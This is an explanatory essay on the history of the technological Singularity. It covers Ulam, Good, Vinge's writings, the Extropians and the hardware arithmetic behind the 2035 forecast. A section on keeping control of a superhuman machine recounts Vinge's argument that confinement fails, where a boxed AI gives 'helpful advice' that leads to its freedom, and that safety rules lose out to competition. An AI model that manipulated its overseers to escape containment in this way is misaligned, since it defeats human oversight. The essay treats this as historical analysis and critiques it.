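# Vernor Vinge's Technological Singularity and the 1990s Forecast of 2035

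## What is the technological Singularity, and who was discussing it around 1990?

The technological Singularity is a proposed point, or short period, in which technology changes human history so much that earlier models of it fail. Most writers who use the term attribute this change to the creation of superhuman intelligence, meaning a mind, machine or otherwise, that exceeds the best human minds across intellectual tasks. Humans would then no longer drive events, and their experience of history would be a poor guide to what followed.

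Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American novelist and academic, popularized the term. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he published his first story in 1965 and was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University until he left in 2000 to write full-time. He also taught computer science there, and much of his fiction is about where computers might lead. *True Names* (1981), the novella that made his reputation, takes place largely inside a computer network.

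Vinge considered his claim modest. "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow," he said, in a remark that the writer Kevin Kelly quoted and Elon University reprints. He went on to say that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it takes only a small leap to imagine machines smarter than any human soon afterwards, and nobody can know what lies beyond that. He made the case at length in a 1993 essay, and during the 1990s his readers commonly guessed that the change would begin "about the year 2035." By then he had already been using the word "Singularity" in his writing for a decade, and the idea was much older.

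### The idea before Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" to describe the course of technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had worked on game theory, quantum mechanics and early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

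Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it is thin evidence. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, and his wording leaves open which of the two men supplied the phrase. The passage is also not about computers. It directly follows von Neumann's worry that civilisation might lose interest in abstract science, and Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computing machines only some pages later, without connecting the two. Ulam also described his first draft as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). The sentence does establish that two mathematicians had talked, by early 1957 at the latest, about acceleration leading up to some kind of limit, an idea that did not depend on a superhuman mind.

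The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving properly, often because its value grows without bound. An *essential* singularity is the wildest kind, because the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any distance of it, however small. Taken strictly, the phrase would suggest that history becomes erratic rather than merely steep. It is hard to know whether anyone meant it that strictly in conversation.

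The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a cause. He based his paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The paper, which most people date to 1965, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided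 it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

This is the argument the philosopher David Chalmers means when he credits Good with the basic reasoning behind the whole subject. Chalmers observes in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" to mean the explosion itself. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises show only that each machine could design a better one. They don't specify how much better it would be or how long each redesign would take, so ever smaller improvements would also satisfy them.

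Little of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is about the intelligence explosion. Most of the paper is about meaning, memory and how groups of brain cells might work together, because Good believed that builders would first have to understand the brain better. In the abstract, he offers a modified version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies and guesses that the first ultraintelligent machine will contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

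### Vinge's column and his novel

Vinge dated his use of the term to a 1982 scientific panel, where it struck him that human-equivalent machines would very soon make everything different. He reasoned that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He turned the idea into a column of about 900 words, which *Omni* magazine published in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists no earlier printed example of the word in this sense, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity."

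In the column Vinge claimed that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This image from physics adds an idea that Ulam's mathematical term lacked, that of a place nobody can see into. Vinge did not present the turning point as a result of accelerating progress, and a machine cleverer than its makers would bring it about even if the progress leading to it were slow and steady.

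Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he and von Neumann both thought the situation would become unknowable. He said von Neumann attributed this to very advanced technology in general, whereas for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than human. Vinge had written in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Good and Vinge therefore both require superhuman intelligence, which Ulam's sentence does not.

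In the *Omni* column, Vinge also complained that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He seems to have used his novels to try different ways around this problem. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend long ages inside stasis fields, where no time passes, and come out to find that everyone else has vanished. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the book only implies that a Singularity took place in the meantime, and the survivors can only guess what happened. Many of Vinge's readers met the idea through this book, but he added in an afterword that he thought a clean vanishing of the human race very unlikely.

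*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) takes another approach, using geography to fit both godlike intelligences and a plot with people into the same story. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on the science-fiction site Tor.com, describes the novel's galaxy, which superhuman beings have divided into regions with different physical rules. In the region where most of the story happens, ships can travel faster than light and computers can match a human mind. Superhuman machines and godlike intelligences belong to a region further out.

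### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Ulam's sentence, unlike Vinge's column, depends on a curve, as do some later attempts to put a date on the Singularity. The type of curve matters a good deal. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, with a fixed doubling time, though people also use the word for anything that speeds up. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity itself, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

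Two hypothetical quantities both start at 1 and first double after 20 years. The first keeps doubling every 20 years, while the second takes 10 years for its next doubling, then 5, then 2.5, and so on.

| Size reached | Fixed doubling time: years elapsed | Doubling time halves at each step: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
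| 32 | 100 | 38.75 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |

The years in the last column are the running totals of 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which approach 40 but never reach it, so every doubling happens before year 40. The second quantity completes its twentieth doubling about twenty minutes before year 40, having grown about a millionfold. The first quantity needs 400 years to grow as much.

Every row of that column lies on the smooth curve size = 40 ÷ (40 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. As *t* approaches 40, the divisor approaches zero and the size grows without limit. The date at which a fitted curve of this kind becomes infinite is its singular date. On this curve, the growth rate is 2.5 per cent a year when the size is 1, 5 per cent when it is 2 and 10 per cent when it is 4.

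For the first quantity, the formula is size = 2 raised to the power *t* ÷ 20, which gives a finite answer for every year and so has no special date. The bend where an exponential seems to "take off" on ordinary graph paper moves when the vertical scale changes. Getting a date from exponential growth therefore requires a threshold from elsewhere, such as the computing power of a brain, and a calculation of when the curve will cross it. A hyperbolic formula itself gives a date, the one at which the quantity becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the growth law has to break down before then, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show what will break it.

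Some of Vinge's readers knew the distinction well. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, consider how the important events of history bunch up towards the present, and they prefer a curve of the form 1/(*T* − *x*), which becomes infinite at the date *T*, to an exponential. They add that the bunching could be a selection effect. (The passage may well be a late addition, since the owner of the site went on editing the page until 2011.)

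### The Extropians and their neighbours

The Extropians, who produced that FAQ, were a circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human life. Max More and Tom Morrow had founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and it gave its readers a name for opinions that many of them already held. More defined "extropy", a play on entropy, as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. An email list and an organisation, the Extropy Institute, grew up around the magazine. The group was libertarian and very hopeful, and two of its official principles were "Boundless Expansion" and "Dynamic Optimism".

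Their reading explains much of their confidence. Krieger and colleagues recommend ten books to newcomers, including *Engines of Creation* by Eric Drexler, who argued that engineers would one day build machines atom by atom, including computers far smaller and faster than any in existence. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed that a sufficiently detailed computer model of a person's nervous system would have that person's identity. Extropians called the transfer "uploading" and expected an uploaded mind to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain. In *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), the journalist Ed Regis wrote about the people who took such ideas seriously. The list also includes Ayn Rand and the economist Julian Simon, who held that more people means more ideas.

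Cryonics gave some of them a personal stake in the timetable. Cryonicists pay to have their bodies frozen at death, in the hope that later technology can repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed them. Many Extropians had signed up. Ralph Merkle, who also wrote about uploading for *Extropy*, summed up the choice in a table of four boxes. The only box marked "You live" is for someone who signs up for cryonics and finds that it works. The table omits the price and the odds, but anyone who reasoned this way had reason to care how soon machines that could repair cells might arrive. The machines Drexler described were the obvious candidates, and the place to argue about them was sci.nanotech, a discussion group on Usenet, the worldwide system of public message boards that predates the web. The Singularity also came up there.

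People did not agree on what "Singularity" meant. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* printed in April 1989, a character explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The character credits Vinge, as "Vernor and Vinge", but doesn't mention superhuman intelligence in the explanation. The first definition in the Extropians' FAQ also leaves it out. It describes a feedback loop in which a technology such as agriculture feeds more people, who then find the next technology sooner because there are more brains to look for it. The writers expect physical limits to slow this process eventually, so they define the Singularity as the time of fastest progress, which is singular because it happens once. Anders Sandberg, who kept a collection of links called *The Singularity* on his Transhuman Page, put a joke definition from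 a mock glossary, "The Techno-Rapture", at the top and conceded that there was "no clear definition".

The debate took place on email lists and in FAQs because the subject fell between computer science, economics and science fiction, and no established journal had an obvious reason to print it. The few people who cared about it lived far apart, and a list let them talk at almost no cost. Lists could also draw in well-known outsiders. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited Good, Moravec, Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson, among others, to comment on Vinge's idea. The exchange ended with two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians list, in which Vinge took part. Vinge had also made his 1993 essay easier to share by attaching a notice that let anyone copy it in full. He saw the medium as a small example of his subject, and wrote that computer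 systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the help of the Usenet "group mind".

The Extropians' FAQ was meant to keep newcomers from reopening old arguments, and several people wrote its answers, each signing with initials. A weakness of FAQs was that a guess listed as "the most common" could spread widely without being credited to anyone, as happened with 2035.

By 1991 Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, had coined "Singularitarian" for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The word later acquired the sense of an activist who works to bring the event about. In the spring of 1994 an outsider writing in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* diagnosed an illness whose sufferers talked excitedly about the Singularity and thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics.

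## What did Vinge argue in 1993, and what dates did he give?

Vinge set out his argument in full in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for the VISION-21 symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly shorter version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter. A later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013), includes comments he added in 2003. In all three versions, Vinge repeated the claim from his *Omni* column that people would soon create superhuman intelligence, and he expected a change comparable to "the rise of human life on Earth".

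### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge described four ways this could happen. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

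Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he also thought the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. This makes them less reassuring than four independent routes, because a lasting halt in hardware progress would hold up all of them. They do differ in what else they need, so someone who doubts that anyone will ever program a mind from scratch can still believe in the other three.

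Vinge emphasized hardware because he thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-level intelligence from machines less powerful than a brain. He allowed one exception, an artificial mind that runs very slowly on weak hardware, but called it far-fetched. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. On this view, the Singularity would probably not come before hardware caught up with the brain, and it could come much later.

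Vinge wrote very little about the step from human-level machines to superhuman ones. He had "little doubt" that if people can build human-level machines, they can build superhuman ones shortly afterwards. The easy way is to run the same mind faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a profoundly different kind of mind, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live a thousand years of dog life without a single human insight. He thought a cleverly rewired dog might do better, but he didn't explain how anyone would find the right wiring. His confidence therefore seems fairly justified for weak superhumanity and much less so for the strong kind, which he considered the better guide to life after the Singularity.

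### Why it would be fast and hard to prevent

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why he expected faster progress. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can try out a plan in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would run these mental trials much faster still. It could also use them to design better minds, so each generation might produce the next in less time. Vinge concluded that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would likely happen in the next century.

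Vinge called this "an exponential runaway", though a process whose steps keep getting shorter is closer to hyperbolic growth. He gave no formula for the process and did not derive a date from it.

Vinge expected some warning. He predicted that machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might be losing his imagination with age. He thought the singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

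Vinge thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if governments try to stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He mentioned the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man" as an example of a ban that works only in fiction. Because his argument applies to every advance, there is no obvious place to stop. Each improvement looks useful by itself, and few look like the creation of a superhuman mind.

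This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement among all the competitors, particularly one that each could verify. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, but he supported this only with the same point about competitive advantage. A working agreement would be designed to remove that advantage.

### Keeping control of a superhuman machine

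Good had counted on the ultraintelligent machine being docile. Vinge replied that Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Rabbits did not design people, however, and whoever designs a machine may have some influence over what it does afterwards. Vinge still had to show that this influence would fail.

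Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligences would soon be available and would threaten human dominance, but he argued that people could contain them with physical barriers or built-in rules and then examine their results safely. Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being prisoners at home, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. While a captor spent one minute reading a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to prepare the next. Vinge had little doubt that over years of subjective time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to lead to freedom.

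The thought experiment shows how large an advantage speed alone would give, since the prisoner is otherwise an ordinary human being. It also depends on the prisoner wanting to leave. That is a safe assumption about a person, but Vinge gave no separate reason to think a machine would want the same.

Built-in rules are meant to control the machine's goals. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which in his stories forbid robots to harm people. Vinge found the idea attractive, imagining a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous model. This objection depends on his earlier argument about competition,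 so it is weaker if people could limit that competition.

If people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, Vinge expected that the result might be "pretty bad". Human extinction was possible, he thought, and might not be the worst outcome. He noted that people treat animals in many different ways. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, he wrote, and some of these might do nothing but process signals. He also recalled a rule that he attributed to Good, though he could not find the source: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, and Vinge conceded that it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

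He still thought people might influence how the change begins, as a small push can start an avalanche. In 2003 Vinge added that planning might help only if the change is slow enough. A "soft takeoff" would take decades, perhaps more than a century, and people could experiment as they went. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours. The hard takeoff that worried him most was an arms race between two countries, in which both surrender human judgment in the last few hours.

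### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge doubted that people could control a separate superhuman machine, so he looked for a route to superhuman intelligence that would include them. He called it Intelligence Amplification (IA), a term he used for anything that helps people find and share information. By this standard, IA was already well under way. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

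He also considered IA "a much easier road" to superhumanity than AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people, and that building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. This argument is strongest for tools that leave the hard thinking to the person. It gives less support to the idea that a person and a tool together could become strongly superhuman, because the person's limits might then hold back the whole system.

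Vinge's suggestions were mostly practical. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and interfaces that would free users from sitting in front of a computer. He thought that a local network might let a team do more than its members could separately. He wrote that the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Other projects involved implants. Even a link to the brain carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection from the start.

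Vinge did not argue for abandoning AI research, since he expected AI and IA to help each other. He had hoped to find clearly safer approaches, but in the end he was sure only that these IA proposals might give people "more options". One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind that engineers built from nothing might be kinder.

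Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, made a more limited case for IA. He argued that it might not slow the transition at all, but could let researchers keep up with events and exercise some control as the runaway approached. He acknowledged the danger from human aggression and proposed reducing it by encouraging public research, because nobody could ban secret military research, and by spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

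### His dates and what they rest on

Vinge made two claims about timing. In his abstract, he wrote that people would have the technological *means* to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the main text, he gave a range of dates for the creation itself, writing that he would be surprised "if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

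He blurred the distinction a little by also writing that he expected the creation itself during the next thirty years. He gave calendar dates in response to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A fixed date such as 2030 can't keep moving forward the way "thirty years from now" can. The magazine version has no abstract, so its readers saw only the claims about the event. Vinge also wrote in the essay that he wished he could view these events from a distance of a thousand years "instead of twenty". That would put them at about 2013, but he probably didn't mean it as a forecast.

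Vinge's confidence is hard to judge because he wrote "surprised" rather than giving a probability. In September 1998 he told the Extropians list how he would bet if he had to, though he called betting "really foolish". He ranked first a very hard takeoff from large numbers of small networked devices, and second no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software. The second of at least five possibilities need not be very likely, but someone who ranks "never" that high should not be very surprised to reach 2031 without a Singularity. Perhaps he meant the date range to apply only if a Singularity happens at all.

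Vinge based his dates "largely" on the trend in computer hardware, which he said had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. He dropped the word "largely" from the magazine version, which left hardware as the only basis he gave. He cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the curve but showed no calculation of his own.

The nearest thing to one is his report of a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Most of the participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. In his book, Moravec had predicted enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010 on a $10 million supercomputer, and by 2030 on a $1,000 personal computer, according to a 1997 mailing-list message, *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is close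 enough to these figures that it may well come from them, although he didn't say so. If it does, it allows little time for the software problems he himself warned about. If the hardware arrived in 2025 and ten years of false starts followed, the Singularity would come in 2035, and nothing in his argument makes that sequence surprising.

Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't mention population growth, and he seems to have regarded it as a separate subject. The reading list for his September 2005 talk includes a paper in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette look for a "finite-time singularity" in world population and economic indices. In his note on the paper, Vinge writes that they come upon strangeness in the near future, "but from a very different direction".

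### What people would see if it failed to come

Vinge also tried to imagine what signs would suggest that no Singularity was coming. He mentioned two well-known critics of machine intelligence, the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that a computer program cannot reproduce human understanding, and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for a mind. He gave more space to a dispute at the 1992 workshop over the brain's computing power. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case computers might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

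A larger gap would, by itself, only delay a Singularity. If computing power doubled every two years, machines would make up a factor of a thousand in about 20 years and a factor of ten billion in about 66, so the more pessimistic figure would move the date from around 2012 to around 2058. To explain how a Singularity might never happen, Vinge reasoned that designing each new generation of hardware would become too complex for people without automated help. If machines could not provide that help, hardware performance would begin to level off "in the early '00s". People would have very powerful equipment, with impressive signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably regard this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in 1969.

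By 2003 Vinge believed he had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might have enough hardware and still fail to organize it into a superhuman mind. He summed this up in a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The counterpoint is that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would yield only linear progress in software. Vinge did not say how to measure the effectiveness of software, so the rule is better as a description of a worry than as a testable claim.

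Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, turned this worry into a story. Ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop asking for faster machines that nobody can properly use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails before reaching any physical limit. Data storage and other simple, regular hardware would be the last to stagnate. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their care homes, asking where the Singularity was. Hardware progress stops in this story because bad software has removed the demand for it, whereas in the 1993 version the lack of automated design stops it directly. The 1993 version is easier to check because Vinge gave a time for the levelling-off to begin.

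### Dates that others attributed to him

Other writers sometimes report Vinge's dates differently. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, a 1997 Principia Cybernetica Web page revised in 2002, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen wrote that Vinge would put the Singularity between 2010 and 2040. Heylighen named no source. He may have heard the range in a talk or a conversation, but it does not match the 1993 essay, and Vinge's later statements don't support it either. In 2003 Vinge called his original range "still reasonable", and Vinge (2010) repeated it.

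Heylighen correctly described the kind of reasoning Vinge used. Principia Cybernetica Web attributes Vinge's dates to the growth of computer-aided intelligence and repeats his example of the PhD with a workstation. The same page also gives the year 2035, which a hurried reader could easily attribute to Vinge, but Heylighen derived it from world population and did not connect it with him.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the Singularity "the Spike". His *Excerpts from The Spike* links Vinge's lecture with the years 2005 to 2030, but gives them as the time when machines might match people, if hardware a hundred or a thousand times better is enough. Vinge had used those years for *greater*-than-human intelligence. In 1998 Broderick gave another estimate for the Singularity, around 2050 or perhaps as early as 2020, but he credited it to "a number of scientists" rather than Vinge.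 The year 2035 falls within the range that Heylighen reported, but five years after the end of the range Vinge actually gave.

### Why he called it a singularity

Principia Cybernetica Web also attributes to Vinge a mathematical argument that he did not make. In Heylighen's account, scientific knowledge doubles in less and less time, and Vinge "would argue" that the doubling time soon reaches zero, so that people would generate infinite knowledge in a finite time. This is easy to infer from the word "singularity", but Vinge's 1993 essay explained the word only as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

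Vinge explained his choice of the word "singularity" more explicitly in his September 2005 talk, saying that he had chosen it by analogy with both mathematics and physics. From mathematics he took the loss of some regularity, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know or predict. His third explanation, followed by a smiley, was "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

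This meaning fits how he used hardware trends. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told computer professionals that the Singularity requires exponential growth in hardware to continue only long enough for people to create their successors. The curve doesn't have to bend upwards, and it can flatten out afterwards. He also advised them not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several possible futures instead.

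## Where did the date 2035 come from, and how was it reckoned from computers?

Some of Vinge's readers trusted trend lines more than he did. In the FAQ by Krieger and colleagues, 2035 is the "most common guess" for when "the near edge of the Singularity" will arrive. The FAQ presents the trend in computer hardware as the strongest argument for this timing, although the figures it gives lead to 2030.

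### Dani Eder's post and the FAQ

The earliest argument for 2035 in the research group AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* is a 1993 post by Dani Eder called "Re: The Singularity". Eder reached the date both by extrapolating computer hardware to the power of a human brain and by extending the hyperbolic growth of world population. The list's entry is a single sentence and includes none of his figures.

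The FAQ answer gives the same date as Eder and the same kind of hardware argument, so Eder may well be its source, or even its writer, but there is no direct evidence for either. Eder is not among the six writers whose initials the FAQ explains, and both answers about the Singularity are unsigned. Sandberg's Transhuman Page credits Eder with an article called "What is the Singularity?" but lists "When will the Singularity Occur?" separately, as part of the Extropians' FAQ, without naming a writer. The FAQ answer also leaves out population growth, which was half of Eder's case.

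Who wrote it affects how much weight the phrase "most common guess" deserves. If many people repeated 2035 because they had read one post, their agreement adds nothing to the reasons in that post.

The FAQ does not define "near edge". The phrase suggests a period that begins in 2035 and later ends, which fits the FAQ's idea of the Singularity as the time of fastest progress. Vinge had used a similar image in his 1993 essay, where he wrote about the coming decades "as we slide toward the edge".

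### Which parts of the answer are original

A copy of the FAQ answer survives on Robert Munafo's website, on a page he last edited in 2011. The Extropy Institute replaced its own version. According to Newstrom (2001), in *ExI*, the Institute put its FAQ back online in December 2001, unfinished, with further sections still under revision.

Munafo's copy has at least three layers. The question is probably original, since Sandberg listed it and described the same definition of the Singularity that appears in the copy. The computer figures are dated 1998 in the text. A remark that clock speeds "finally started to reach an asymptote at about 5 GHz" must be later, because the calculation next to it uses a 300 MHz chip. The closing paragraph, on the bunching of historical events, is probably Munafo's own work, since he makes the same argument on a companion page, *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025), with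 a list of "revolutions" from language to mass-produced computers.

The year 2035 may therefore be older than the calculation that now supports it.

### The calculation

The FAQ's five-step calculation compares the raw processing rate of a brain with that of the computers a person could buy for the cost of hiring one engineer.

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each neuron can fire up to 1,000 times a second. If every firing at every synapse counts as one bit, the brain handles 10¹¹ × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10¹⁷ bits a second.
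2. A 300 MHz chip ticks 300 million times a second. If it handles 64 bits at each tick, its rate is about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second.
3. The cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 complete PCs, which together handle about 2 × 10¹² bits a second.
4. The brain's rate is therefore about 50,000 times higher.
5. Sixteen doublings multiply computing power by 65,536, which is enough to close the gap. At two years for each doubling, they take 32 years.

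Adding 32 years to 1998 gives 2030. To reach 2035, the same method would need 18.5 doublings, or a roughly 370,000-fold gap, so an engineer would have to cost as much as about 14 PCs rather than 100.

Somebody may have updated the computer figures in 1998 and left the old date in place. The same method gives about 2033 for a 33 MHz, 32-bit chip, which was common in PCs in 1993. That is closer to 2035, though it doesn't show that anyone made this calculation. The writer may also have allowed a few years for software, or reported what people on the list were saying. Eder also had a second argument for 2035, so the date need not have come from hardware alone.

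The comparison with an engineer bases the threshold on cost. A single PC would not match the brain until about 2043, but the writer argued that by 2030 a brain's worth of processing would cost no more than an engineer, and that "the total amount of brain-power available (human + computer)" would then start to jump. The number of human brains grows by a per cent or two a year, whereas anything that doubles every two years grows by 41 per cent a year. Once machines made up most of the total, the total would grow at nearly their rate. When that happened would depend on how many machines people bought as well as on the price of each. Adding human and computer brain-power together also means little unless a computer's raw processing can do the same work as a person's thinking.

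### How far the date moves

The date depends on two uncertain numbers, the brain's processing rate and the doubling time of computing power. At a two-year doubling time, each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by nearly seven years. The FAQ used the peak firing rate for every neuron. If neurons instead averaged ten firings a second, the brain's total would fall by a factor of 100 and the date would move to about 2016. If the peak rate were kept but each neuron had 10,000 synapses rather than 1,000, the date would be about 2036.

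People also disagreed about the doubling time. Krieger and colleagues write that computing power per unit of money doubles about every two years, a rate they call "pretty constant" since ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), Bostrom wrote that the doubling time for processor speed had fallen from two years to eighteen months about fifteen years earlier, and that the latest data suggested as little as twelve months.

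The table shows what the FAQ's method gives for different combinations, starting from 2 × 10¹² bits a second in 1998.

| Brain's processing rate (bits a second) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (a hundredth of the FAQ's figure) | 2007 | 2011 | 2016 |
| 10¹⁷ (the FAQ's figure) | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁹ (a hundred times the FAQ's figure) | 2020 | 2031 | 2043 |

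The FAQ's inputs give 2029 here rather than 2030 because the gap is 15.6 doublings, which the writer rounded up to 16. The dates cover 36 years, and somebody in 1998 could have defended most of these inputs. The calculation was therefore a reasonable way to argue that brain-equivalent hardware would probably arrive in the first half of the twenty-first century, but it gave no good reason to prefer 2035 to 2025 or 2015.

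### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The FAQ writer counted everything a brain's parts could possibly do. Hans Moravec instead estimated how much computing it would take to match the results of a piece of nervous tissue. He chose the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because people understood its circuits best. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) compared the cells that detect edges and motion with robot programs that did the same jobs, and concluded that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of one retina.

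In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) then scaled this up to the whole brain, estimating a total of ten trillion (10¹³) arithmetic operations a second, or the power of about ten thousand supercomputers of the day. Divided among the FAQ's 10¹¹ neurons, this is only 100 operations a second each, whereas the FAQ writer allowed each neuron a million bits a second.

Moravec's method has the advantage of starting from programs that worked. It also avoids counting activity that a well-written program could do without. Its weak point is scaling up from the retina, which may not be typical of the brain. Nobody could write a program that matched the parts responsible for language or planning, so Moravec could not repeat the comparison there.

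The two estimates give closer dates than the difference between them suggests. Moravec wrote in 1995 that a whole brain would take a million personal computers, which means he assumed each PC performed only about ten million operations a second. The FAQ uses a much larger figure for the brain, but this is partly offset by its very generous figure for the chip, since few programs fully use all 64 bits at every tick.

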